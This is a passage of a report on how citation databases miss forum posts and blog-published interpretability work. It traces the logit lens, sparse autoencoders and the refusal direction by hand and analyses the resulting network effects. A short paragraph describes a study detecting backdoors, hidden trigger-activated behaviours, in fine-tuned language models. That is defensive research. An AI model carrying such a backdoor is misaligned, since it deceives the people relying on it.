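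The table covers 110 consecutive entries, from Arditi to Friedman, in the alphabetical reference list of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Entries that point only to a forum post, a Thread article or a company web page count as informal. Entries that give a journal, conference, book or arXiv preprint count as formal, as do Distill articles, which have DOIs.

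| What the entry points to | Entries | Share | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, journal articles, books and other documents | 55 | 50% | Formal |
| arXiv preprints | 34 | 31% | Formal |
| Distill | 3 | 3% | Formal |
| Alignment Forum | 9 | 8% | Informal |
| Transformer Circuits Thread | 4 | 4% | Informal |
| LessWrong | 3 | 3% | Informal |
| Company web pages | 2 | 2% | Informal |

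The informal entries make up 18 of 110, or 16%. Three works appear twice in the list, one of them a forum post, and removing the duplicates leaves 17 of 107, still 16%. Some of these 17 works may have a formal copy that the entry doesn't mention, so at most 16% of the works in this part of the list have no formal copy.

The results depend heavily on how entries are categorized. If Distill counted as a blog, the share would be 19%. Under a rule like Barez and colleagues', at least 47% of the entries would be green, and about two-thirds of those would be arXiv preprints.

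The 16% is several times the roughly 2.6% implied by Zhao and colleagues' audit, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Some AI topics depend far more on the web. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming by giving instructions to an AI model, cites 123 sources, and only 44 of them are peer-reviewed papers, preprints or independent research reports.

To estimate roughly how the two kinds of loss might combine, suppose that 16% of an interpretability paper's references are informal and Semantic Scholar has no records for them. If it stores links for 81% of the rest, as in Gomm and colleagues' sample, about 68% of all the references become citation links. The true figure would be higher if some of the posts have records, and the 81% may not hold for interpretability because it comes from a different field.

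The 16% is also uncertain. Even with a random sample of 110 entries, the true share for such papers could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 24%. These entries are a continuous stretch of an alphabetical list, so a few prolific authors can change the result. Lawrence Chan is the first author of three of the nine Alignment Forum entries. The last 20 entries in Barez and colleagues' bibliography, from Zeiler to Zucchet, include no informal publications, although the survey cites *Towards Monosemanticity* and other Thread articles elsewhere. Papers by people who post on the forums probably also cite more posts than other papers do.

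Many of the informal entries would be hard for a database to match even if it had the right records. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists a post by Bloom and Lin on the logit lens twice, once with the forum's name in the title and once with the forum as the venue. Its entry for *Towards Monosemanticity* gives one author, a month and a web address but no title, so software that matches by title cannot match it. Another of its entries points to a single section of a progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. It dates a well-known post on causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network, to October 2022, while *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) dates the post to December.

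Calculating a share of references also gives every reference equal weight. Bereska and Gavves' bibliography, which lists the pages where each work is cited, shows that they cite Stephen Casper's series of forum posts on interpretability for engineers on five pages and a conference paper he co-wrote on only one. Barez and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues' work as their example of one of the field's main approaches, which puts practical safety uses ahead of complete understanding. Losing the reference to Casper's series or to Nanda and colleagues' work would matter more than losing a passing mention in a long list.

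### Citations between posts

Counts like these include only the informal work that formal papers cite. An author who learned an idea from a forum post may have cited a later conference paper instead, or nothing. A post that influenced only other posts doesn't appear in the counts.

In the neuron dispute of autumn 2026, for example, the forum posts by testingthewaters and inneratom-ai both respond to Goodfire's work. An audit of every reference in journal articles, conference papers and preprints would miss both connections, because they exist only in the posts. Finding them requires collecting links from the posts.

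## What missing documents do to citation counts and lineages

A work without a record loses its whole citation count. Its absence can also break any lineage that runs through it, which affects the other works in that lineage. The longer a lineage is, the more likely it is to break.

Counts are the simpler part. For a work that has a record:

citations shown = true citations × share of citing works that the database holds × share of their references that it matches

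For a work with no record, the database shows no citations, whatever the true number.

Two works can be cited equally often and still show very different citation counts, even if the database has records for both. Suppose each has 100 true citations and the database matches 81% of references, roughly Semantic Scholar's rate in Gomm and colleagues' sample. A work cited mostly by conference papers would show 77 citations if the database held 95% of the citing works. A work cited mostly by forum posts would show 32 if the database held 40% of them. Putting a post on arXiv gives it a record, but doesn't recover the citations it receives from other posts.

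Suppose the database is missing a random share u of the documents. A citation link appears only if both documents are in the database, so about (1 − u)² of the links survive. Tracing a lineage usually requires several links in a row. If a path between two indexed works runs through k other documents, the database must contain all k, so the path survives with probability (1 − u)ᵏ.

| Share of documents missing | Links that survive | Paths through 1 document | Paths through 3 | Paths through 5 |
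|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 16% | 71% | 84% | 59% | 42% |
| 25% | 56% | 75% | 42% | 24% |

The 16% row uses the share of informal entries in the reference list sampled earlier. It is only an illustration, since a share of references isn't a share of documents.

Matching errors make this worse. A path through three documents has four links, and if the database has an 81% chance of matching each link, the 59% in the table falls to about 26%. Alternative routes help, since with perfect matching, two works joined by two separate routes of that length would stay connected about 83% of the time.

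### Eight documents, two of them posts

A small example shows how far off the random formula can be. Eight documents, A to H, appeared in alphabetical order. Six are papers in the database, and B and F are blog posts missing from it.

| Document | Cites | True citations | Shown when B and F have no records | Shown when B and F have cited-only records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
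| B (post) | A | 4 | none | 3 |
| C | A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F (post) | B, C | 1 | none | 1 |
| G | F | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H | D, G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 3 | 7 |

B is the most cited document, with four citations, but the database shows none of them. Five of the ten links start or end at B, and three start or end at F. The link between these two posts is included in both counts, so seven links disappear in all. Only C's citation of A and H's citations of D and G are left.

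H's ancestors are the works it cites directly or through other works. It has six, all the other works except E, but the database shows only two, D and G. All four routes from H back to A run through B or F. If only one of those posts were missing, H would still have a route to A.

With a quarter of the documents missing, the formula predicts that 56% of the links will survive. The exact average over all possible pairs of missing documents in this small network is 54%. Here only 30% survive, because B and F are so well connected that removing any other pair would lose no more links, though a few pairs would lose as many. If the database lacked E and H instead, seven links would survive, and so would every lineage among the other six documents. The share of documents missing is therefore a poor guide to how many links and lineages are lost, unless one also knows which documents are missing.

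Suppose the database now creates cited-only records for B and F, which can receive citations but have no reference lists. This restores four links, for a total of seven out of ten, and B is again the most cited document, with three citations. But following citations back from H still doesn't lead to A or C. One trail runs from H through D to B and stops there, because the database has no record that B cites A. The other stops at F, whose references are also missing.

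In general, with cited-only records, a link survives whenever the citing work has a reference list, so the expected share of surviving links rises from (1 − u)² to 1 − u. A path between two papers still needs a reference list from every document along it, so its chance of surviving stays at (1 − u)ᵏ. Cited-only records can therefore repair most of a database's citation counts without restoring any of the broken lineages between papers.

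### Experiments with missing data

Sociologists met the same problem in surveys that ask people to name their friends or colleagues, because some people don't answer or never get the questionnaire. To measure the effect of the missing data, researchers usually take a network they treat as complete, delete part of it and see how much the results change.

In *Effects of missing data in social networks*, Kossinets (2006) simulated missing data in a network of physicists who had written papers together. The network had 16,726 authors and 22,016 papers, posted between 1995 and 1999 in one section of what is now arXiv. In some simulations, Kossinets removed authors at random. In others, he kept the chosen authors in the network as "non-respondents" and removed only the links between two non-respondents, since a coauthor who did respond could still report a shared link. He counted an error of up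 to 10% as tolerable.

The average number of collaborators stayed within the limit until about 10% of authors were missing, but it tolerated about 30% non-response. The largest connected group stayed within the limit only until about 8% of authors were missing. In a toy network of seven people, leaving out one well-connected person lowered the average number of links by 25%, while non-response from three people lowered it by less than 15%.

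A cited-only record resembles a survey non-respondent in that other documents still point to it, but it loses more links. Either of two co-authors can report the link between them, so that link is lost only if both fail to respond. A citation is listed only in the citing document, so if a post's reference list is missing, no other document can supply it. At a 25% rate, random non-response loses about 6% of links, while cited-only records lose 25%.

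These experiments removed authors at random, as did most of the early work. Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006), in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, generated random networks of various sizes and densities, then deleted or added nodes or links at random. They tested measures of centrality, which score how important each node is by its position in the network. As the errors increased, all the measures lost accuracy smoothly, predictably and in much the same way. This suggested that analysts could put confidence intervals around their scores. But the result applies to random networks with random errors, and when a research field's literature is missing its blog posts, neither the network nor the errors are random.

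Smith and Moody (2013), in *Structural effects of network sampling coverage I*, removed random nodes from 12 real networks. In-degree, the number of links that point to a node, was robust. In a citation network, in-degree is the citation count. Distances between nodes were much harder to recover, which is a problem for tracing lineages. Measurements were generally more robust in larger and more centralized networks.

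Smith, Moody and Morgan (2017), in *Network sampling coverage II*, dropped the assumption that nodes go missing at random and found more bias when central nodes were more likely to be missing. Similarly, *Connectivity of random graphs after centrality-based vertex removal* proves that, for a standard type of random network, removing nodes with more links leaves a smaller connected core. The B and F example is an extreme case of this.

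It isn't obvious which case interpretability resembles. The missing documents include forum posts that hardly anyone has read, and losing those has little effect on other documents' lineages. They may also include a few posts that much of the field builds on. The average damage per missing document could even be smaller than the random formula predicts, while the most important lineages are badly damaged.

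The missing posts also cluster in one part of the literature. According to *The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures*, losing clustered nodes usually makes centrality measures less unreliable than losing the same number at random. The exception is betweenness in scale-free networks, where a few nodes have a very large share of the links. Citation networks tend to have this structure, and people use betweenness to find the works that connect a field.

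### Betweenness and main paths

Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. It is the sum, over all pairs of other nodes, of the share of shortest paths between them that pass through the node.

In the example, B lies on the only shortest path to A from each of D, E and H, which gives it three points. F and G each have two shortest paths to A, one of them through B, so they add half a point each and bring B's total to four. F also scores four, D and G score two each, C scores one and the rest score zero.

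Without B and F, no path is longer than one link, so every document in the database has a betweenness score of zero. Adding cited-only records restores B and F, but they still score zero because no path can continue past them. D and G now score highest, with one point each. An analyst who used betweenness to find the key works would pick these two papers, which built on the posts, rather than the posts themselves.

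Shvydun (2025), in *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data*, compared 16 measures on 113 networks, making 1,000 altered copies of each network for each type and level of error. Even with 30% of links removed at random, the ranking of nodes by number of links had an average correlation of at least 0.78 with the original ranking. Most measures based on betweenness were among the most sensitive, because removing a link can reroute many shortest paths. Most of these networks have fewer than 100 nodes, 44% of them are networks of film characters, and none has directed links, so the exact figures may not carry over to citations. The contrast between link counts and betweenness still agrees with Smith and Moody's finding that in-degree is robust.

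Main path analysis, which Hummon and Doreian proposed in 1989, is a method for tracing how a field developed. *Understanding Main Path Analysis* (Price and Evans, 2025) describes the usual version. It starts from all the paths between an early work and a late one, not just the shortest, and weights each link by its traversal count, the number of these paths that pass through it. The main path is the one whose links have the highest total weight.

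There are four paths from H back to A in the example:

| Path | Traversal counts of its links | Total |
|---|---|---|
| H, D, B, A | 1 + 1 + 3 | 5 |
| H, G, F, C, A | 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 9 |
| H, G, F, B, A | 3 + 3 + 1 + 3 | 10 |
| H, G, F, C, B, A | 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 3 | 12 |

The last is the main path, and it includes both posts. Without them, there is no path from H to A. With cited-only records there still isn't one, and the method finds at best two short paths of equal weight, from H to B and from H to F, each of which makes a post look like the start of the field.

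Main path analysis has problems even with complete data. *Intermediacy of publications* (2018) shows that it tends to favour long paths over short ones. Here it passes over D, which is on the most direct route. The method can also be very selective. In *Cited References and Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) as Two Different Knowledge Representations* (2016), one version kept 40 of 3,416 documents. One of the 40 was a retracted paper, and 13 of its 16 citations from others on the path came after the retraction.

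Price and Evans object to reporting only a single path, because many works off the path are about as important. They tested the method on more than twenty real networks and recommend looking at all the works on the longest paths instead, which is simpler and finds most of the same key works. This would protect against losing one post if other long paths avoided it. It wouldn't help in the example, where the only longest path is the main path.

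### Which way the errors run

If missing documents only added noise, a large enough sample would average it out. Some of the errors have a consistent direction, though.

Credit moves to the first indexed paper. Someone who traces H's ideas back through D finds no earlier work in the database, and may conclude that D introduced the ideas it took from B. D's citation count doesn't rise at first. But authors who search the database for a source will find D and not B, and if they cite D, their reference lists will name D, so adding B's record later won't transfer those citations to B.

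Cited-only records shift credit the other way, from the work a post built on to the post itself. This affects the disruption index, a popular measure of whether a work displaced its predecessors. The index takes the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, subtracts the number that cite both, and divides by the number that cite the work, its references or both. B's true score is 0.5, because D, E and F cite B alone and C cites both B and A. A cited-only record lists no references for B, so all four papers count as citing B alone and B gets the maximum score of 1.

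Empty reference lists are common enough in citation databases to have caused a dispute over whether science has become less disruptive. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) compared papers from 1945 to 2010 found in both Web of Science and SciSciNet, a large dataset for research on science. SciSciNet had no references for 22.6% of these papers, and Web of Science had none for 4.6%. Most of the papers with no references in SciSciNet had some in Web of Science, so they only appeared to cite no earlier work.

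Missing documents also make a field look younger. If the eight documents had come out one a year from 2018 to 2025, H's lineage would appear to start with D in 2021, three years late. Including cited-only records would move the start back to B in 2019, still a year late. If a field's newest work is mostly in posts, the database also makes the field look less active than it is.

Finally, missing documents make groups of researchers look more separate than they are. All eight documents in the example are connected if one ignores the direction of the links. Without B and F, they fall into three pieces: A with C, D with G and H, and E alone. An analyst could easily take these for three communities that don't read each other, even though all three cite the same post or build on it. Cited-only records do fix this problem, because C, D and E all point to B, which connects the three pieces.

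Gomm and colleagues would have had this problem if they had relied on OpenAlex alone. It contained so few of the links they were looking for that almost any two groups would have looked isolated from each other.

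## Three lines of work traced by hand

Unlike the eight-document example, a real field has no complete list of citations, so the only way to check a database's record of a lineage is to read the papers and posts and note whom each author credits. Three well-known results in interpretability make useful tests because their authors published them in different ways. The logit lens is still a forum post after more than six years. Sparse autoencoders developed through both posts and papers, and the refusal direction went from a forum to a major conference in eight months.

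### The logit lens

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest version represents each token as a list of 1,600 numbers, which 48 layers adjust in turn. A fixed matrix then converts the final list into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's guess at the next token. In the August 2020 LessWrong post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to the lists in the middle of the network and found that the intermediate guesses often made sense. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, an early guess of "oreceptor" changes to the correct "oregressive" in later layers.

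nostalgebraist had not seen anyone else make this observation, and warned that the lens recovers only some of the information inside the model. Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested comparing the layers with the model's input as well as its output. nostalgebraist added the extra plots to the post, and they weakened the original impression that the model throws its input away almost immediately. A database that stores only titles, authors and references has no place for that kind of contribution.

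The method did badly on some other models. On 17 May 2021, nostalgebraist edited the post to link to a notebook, a web page of runnable code, that tries the lens on several more models, including the GPT-Neo family. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) addressed the problem in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They credit nostalgebraist (2020) with introducing the technique and cite a 2021 work by the same author, presumably the notebook, for the failure on GPT-Neo and a partial fix. The paper therefore started from a weakness that nostalgebraist had already documented somewhere even less formal than the original post.

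Each layer of these models adds a correction to the list of numbers it receives, and the logit lens in effect sets all the remaining corrections to zero. Belrose and colleagues showed that this skews the guesses. In a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, the average guess at most layers was about 4 to 5 bits away from the final output, where bits measure the gap between two probability distributions. The gap between the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times larger was only 0.0068 bits. Their solution, the tuned lens, adds a small trained adjustment for each layer.

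One formula covers the original lens and the main later ones:

guesses at a layer = softmax(W × norm(M × h + b))

Here h is the layer's list of numbers, W is the model's output matrix, "norm" is the rescaling step the model applies before W, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. In the logit lens, M leaves h unchanged and b is zero. In the tuned lens, M and b are trained so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible.

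### Where the J-lens comes from

The J-lens, from Gurnee and colleagues' July 2026 Thread article *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses the same formula with b set to zero and a different M. The J stands for Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a tiny change in each number at one layer affects each number at the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over many positions in a thousand prompts. Averaging removes effects specific to one context and keeps what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

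The J-lens has at least three acknowledged predecessors. The earliest is the logit lens, which was introduced in a forum post and has a similar premise. The J-lens also "inherits from the tuned lens the idea of computing a per-layer linear map", and its averaged Jacobian is related to one that Hernandez and colleagues used to approximate how a model gets from a subject to one of its attributes.

Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* explains what the J-lens changed. When a model processes a sentence about basketball, a trained map like the tuned lens predicts what the last layer will contain, including the associations that later layers will add. A Jacobian shows what the model would become more likely to say if the basketball concept were very slightly stronger, which excludes those associations. Nanda considers the Jacobian a better guide to what the layer contains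 at that moment.

People can cite this work as the Thread article, the arXiv copy, or a shorter companion post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which Anthropic published the same day as the article. The arXiv copy had been available for months by November, but *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) still listed the article as a Thread publication with no arXiv number, so OpenCitations would get no link from that reference.

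Formal papers picked up the J-lens quickly. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) adapts it to models that run the same layers repeatedly, and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tests predictions about which directions it finds. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) and *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) use it as an existing tool. Both credit only Gurnee and colleagues when introducing the lens. That is normal practice, but anyone tracing the tool from either paper has to go through the Gurnee article to reach nostalgebraist.

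A recorded citation can also point to the wrong earlier work. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* cites the 2022 induction heads article in a sentence about the J-space, the set of activations that can be built from a few J-lens directions. Nobody had defined the J-space in 2022. A database would store this as an ordinary citation link, and someone counting links would have no reason to doubt it.

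### Variants on the forums, and a failure on GPT-2

Petrowitsch and colleagues' paper shows how much a formal result can depend on informal ones. They compared methods for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, in fine-tuned models. The best method compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and reads the difference through the J++-lens. In 11 of 12 settings, its first ten tokens included a word that revealed the backdoor, although in one of the 11 the word turned out not to be specific to the backdoor.

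Ayonrinde and Lindsey published the J++-lens on LessWrong in 2026. It sorts activations into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each and weights the clusters by how well their readouts work. It also changes the backward pass so that less noise builds up. Only six of the 62 references in Petrowitsch and colleagues' paper point to forum posts, Thread articles or a company research note, but those six include the sources for all three lenses the paper used. Without them, the reference list would be about 10% shorter and would lack the source of the winning method.

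The R-lens, another variant from the Alignment Forum, makes much the same change to the backward calculation. Its developers reported clearer readouts at early layers, with a benefit that grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, compared the R-lens with the J-lens and found no improvement at early layers on the paper's own task. Barez and colleagues also cite the R-lens work in their survey. Formal papers do cite these posts, and within months.

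A less favorable post, also on LessWrong, compares the J-lens with the logit lens on two small versions of GPT-2. The test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would choose next. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model. In the larger, 355-million-parameter model, the J-lens did better at one layer out of 23, by a negligible margin. It also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, where its design should have helped. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 changed almost nothing.

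A coding mistake seems unlikely. The author, a self-described beginner, checked that the code exactly reproduced the logit lens when M left the activations unchanged, and checked the gradients against small changes to the actual network. The small amount of data doesn't easily explain the result either, since Nanda observes that ten short prompts seem to be enough to fit the J-lens.

The test favours the logit lens in other ways. As Belrose and colleagues noted, the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, so the J-lens had less to correct. The main measure also scores next-token prediction, whereas Gurnee and colleagues are mostly interested in concepts that the model uses but doesn't output. Nanda reproduced their core findings on Qwen 3.6, which has 27 billion parameters, about 76 times as many as the larger GPT-2. The failure looks more like a limit of the method on small models than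 a refutation of the original article. The result is still useful to anyone planning to use the J-lens on a small model.

One of the checks in the GPT-2 post came from a forum comment. A user called phoenix had estimated that a term shared by both lenses has a correlation of about 0.67 with how common a token is. The author measured 0.66, corrected for the effect and found that the J-lens still did worse than the other lens. The post lists the comment separately in its references, but a citation database is very unlikely to create a record for it.

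| Date | Document | Outlet | Formal copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | The logit lens, by nostalgebraist | LessWrong | None known |
| May 2021 | Notebook extending it to more models | Google Colab | None known |
| March 2023 | The tuned lens, by Belrose and colleagues | arXiv | Published as a paper |
| July 2026 | The J-lens, by Gurnee and colleagues | Transformer Circuits Thread | arXiv, within weeks |
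| 2026, after July | The R-lens | Alignment Forum | None known |
| 2026, after July | The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey | LessWrong | None known |
| 2026, after July | The test on GPT-2 | LessWrong | None known |

If a database held only formal papers and formal copies, a reader starting from Petrowitsch and colleagues would find the tuned lens and perhaps the J-lens, but not the J++-lens or the logit lens. The technique would appear to begin in March 2023, two and a half years later than it did. A reader looking through the papers that cite the J-lens would also find many successful uses but not the failure on GPT-2.

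Many more citations are lost between posts. The logit lens page lists more than 60 forum posts and comments that link to it, dated from September 2020 to July 2026. At least 20 of them came out before March 2023, including Millidge and Black's November 2022 post on reading a model's weights with the same technique. Belrose and colleagues cite that post alongside nostalgebraist's, so one line of citations from the logit lens to the tuned lens passes through a second forum post.

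Authors who write about the lenses themselves, at least, still seem to credit the original post, even though the last section suggested that credit tends to move to the first indexed paper. Belrose and colleagues, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, and Petrowitsch and colleagues all name nostalgebraist. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) also link to the post in *Lenses*, a chapter of online teaching material, and describe it as the first attempt of its kind, but they call it "an anonymous blog post". Without the pseudonym, readers lose the simplest way to connect the post to its author's other work.

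### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of simpler features, with only a few active at a time. It computes the features f from an activation x, then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(A × x + a)

rebuilt x = B × f + c

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices A and B and the constants a and c to reduce the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the total size of the features. The penalty pushes most features to zero, and researchers hope the rest correspond to recognizable concepts. A heavier penalty leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

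Interpretability researchers usually begin the story in December 2022, when Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on the Alignment Forum, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial data from known features and showed that an autoencoder could recover those features. Their results on a small language model were much less conclusive. Millidge also co-wrote the post on reading weights, contributing to both lineages within a few weeks.

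Two teams reported results on language models the following autumn. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on arXiv in September 2023 and later presented it at ICLR. In October, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on the Thread, after splitting the 512 neurons of a very small language model into several thousand features. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features.

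The doubts appeared in both forum posts and papers. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on LessWrong that simple classifiers trained directly on activations were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than classifiers built on autoencoder features. The team then gave the method a lower priority. A month earlier, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues had reached a similarly sceptical conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, an arXiv paper later presented at ICML. A database user would therefore find some of the criticism, but not the decision by one of the largest teams in the field to move away from the method.

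The usual story also leaves out an earlier paper. In March 2021, 21 months before the interim report, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun posted *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* on arXiv. They applied sparse coding, which breaks data into a few active parts, to the internal activations of BERT, a language model from Google. They found components that represented anything from the meanings of single words to longer patterns in a text. Olshausen had helped develop sparse coding in the 1990s to explain how the brain's visual system represents images.

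Sparse coding solves a small optimization problem for each activation, while a sparse autoencoder learns a single formula that computes the features directly. The formula is less exact but takes much less compute to run on millions of activations, which helps explain why later teams preferred it. But the main idea of rewriting a transformer's activations as a sparse combination of learned features was already there in 2021.

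Cunningham and colleagues credit both predecessors and name the interim report as the one that motivated their work. This supports the usual story about what prompted the later research, but that story is wrong about who first applied dictionary learning to a transformer. Anyone who relied only on links between forum posts could easily repeat the mistake.

| Date | Document | Outlet | Formal copy |
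|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Yun and colleagues | arXiv, then a workshop | Published as a paper |
| December 2022 | Interim report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | Alignment Forum | None known |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | arXiv, then ICLR | Published as a paper |
| October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Transformer Circuits Thread | None known by 2025 |
| May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Transformer Circuits Thread | arXiv, apparently in May 2026 |
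| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues | arXiv, then ICML | Published as a paper |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind's negative results | LessWrong | None known |

Cunningham and colleagues cite both Yun and colleagues and the interim report, but a database of formal papers would keep only the first of these links. Until the 2026 arXiv copy, it would also lose every link to or from the two Thread articles. It would show a 2021 workshop paper followed by a 2023 conference paper and a 2025 critique, with no sign that the work that prompted the 2023 paper is missing. This is arguably worse than an obvious gap. The usual forum history instead omits the work that came first.

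The connection between sparse autoencoders and the logit lens also appears mostly in forum posts, and without them the two methods would look more separate than they were in practice. Between February and July 2024, five forum posts with sparse autoencoders or *Scaling Monosemanticity* in their titles linked to the original logit lens post. One of them, by Bloom and Lin, uses the logit lens to see which tokens a feature makes the model more likely to write, which is a quick way to guess what the feature represents.

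### The refusal direction

Companies train chat models to decline some requests. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that, in the models they studied, this behaviour depends largely on a single direction in the activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers at a layer, and its strength can vary between requests. The result was surprising because refusal looks like a complicated judgment. The finding also gave researchers a simple quantity to measure when studying how safety training works.

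Arditi and Oscar Obeso posted initial experiments on one chat model in December 2023. The main forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, followed on 27 April 2024 and was introduced as a preview of a paper. The paper came out on arXiv in June under a slightly different title, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and was presented at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in December.

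The formal copy has nearly everything a citation database needs: an identifier, a reference list, and a title so close to the post's that software matching by title could probably connect references to either version. Petrowitsch and colleagues list it as a NeurIPS paper, in the same bibliography that lists the logit lens and the J++-lens as LessWrong posts. A reader who follows that reference will find the work and its sources.

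But the date in a typical reference is misleading. "NeurIPS 2024" alone suggests December, eight months after the finding became public, and even the arXiv date is about two months late. The author list also grew from five people on the post to seven on the paper. A historian who wanted to know who had done what by April would need the post.

Someone who reads only the copy also misses the discussion under the post, where readers could question the result before the paper was final, and the December experiments, which show how the project began. These losses matter to someone studying how the research developed, but very little to most people who want to cite or check the finding.

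*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder and colleagues, followed the same route, appearing on the forum on 5 September 2025, on arXiv in October and at ICLR in 2026. Petrowitsch and colleagues use it as one of their main points of comparison and cite the conference version. Minder and colleagues interpret their results with the logit lens, and their forum post links directly to nostalgebraist's 2020 post on it. A database can capture that connection only if it has a record for the 2020 post, however well it indexes the newer paper. A formal version adds a record for that work only, so any earlier informal work it builds on still needs its own record.

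### Counterexamples, but no error rate

All three cases are famous, so they are weak evidence of how often databases lose the origin of an idea. Authors are more likely to credit a famous post, and someone is more likely to have written down its history. Tracing by hand relies on what people acknowledge, so it could not have found a post that influenced a few papers but was never credited. Estimating how often origins are lost would require tracing the main method in each of a random sample of interpretability papers.

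The cases also involve some of the same people. Millidge worked on both the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. Gurnee and Nanda co-authored the refusal paper, and later Gurnee led the J-lens work and Nanda reviewed it. Perhaps this small circle, many of whom read the same forums, credits posts more reliably than the rest of the field does.

A single case is enough to disprove a general rule, though. Not every important post eventually gets a formal copy, since the logit lens apparently still has none, and researchers were building new methods on it in 2026. The 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues shows that the forums don't preserve a complete history of the ideas discussed there either. Adding blog posts to a citation database would have fixed the first problem, but fixing the second also requires someone to read the older academic literature.

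## Citation studies of interpretability and AI safety, and what they left out

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested a common criticism of interpretability, that it has little effect on how people build language models. Their paper, *From Insights to Actions*, is the main published citation study of the field. They began with 9,248 papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP). They used Semantic Scholar to find the works that these papers cite and the works that cite them, producing a graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citation links. They also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, and read the titles and abstracts of 556 papers from the graph to sort them by theme.

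Both conferences sort papers into topic tracks, and 477 of the starting papers were in the interpretability and analysis track. The track is broad, covering studies of models' limits and robustness as well as their inner workings. For papers from other venues, Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract.

### The case that interpretability matters to NLP

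Most citations to the interpretability papers appeared to come from other tracks, but the classifier exaggerates this result. On the 556 hand-labelled papers, it was right every time it chose interpretability, but it found only 42% of the interpretability papers. Citations from the papers it misses count as coming from outside the field, so this error inflates the outside share, although Mosbach and colleagues consider it conservative.

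They repeated the count using only ACL and EMNLP papers, whose tracks are listed in conference records. Interpretability papers received 2,283 citations, of which 846 came from other interpretability papers and the remaining 63% from outside the track. That outside share was about average among the tracks. Interpretability papers made up 11.2% of the references in the large language models track, but only 1.3% of those in sentiment analysis.

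The papers also often lay on the shortest paths between other papers. Their median betweenness was 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the large language models track at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷.

The evidence on influence was more mixed. Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 papers from other areas that Semantic Scholar labeled as drawing heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over a third of these proposed a new method, which is good evidence against the complaint. But of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work.

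In the survey, 133 of the 138 respondents thought interpretability was important. Most thought NLP would still have progressed without it, but more slowly. Among respondents who work on other topics, 60% said interpretability gives them research ideas.

### Can a survey make up for the missing posts?

Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a vast amount of mechanistic interpretability work appeared on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and company blogs, and that their analysis may miss influential work there. According to *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe's (2024) history of the field, researchers shared most mechanistic work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invite-only workshops until mid-2023. The gap is therefore worse because the citation study stops at about the time this work began to reach conferences in larger numbers.

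Better coverage in Semantic Scholar would not have solved the problem, because Mosbach and colleagues collected only citations to and from ACL and EMNLP papers. A Thread article with a Semantic Scholar record could enter the graph if an EMNLP paper cited it, but its citations from ICML papers and forum posts would still be missing. Mosbach and colleagues also left out the 4.9% of papers that had no abstract in either Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex, which probably removed some web articles that would otherwise have been included.

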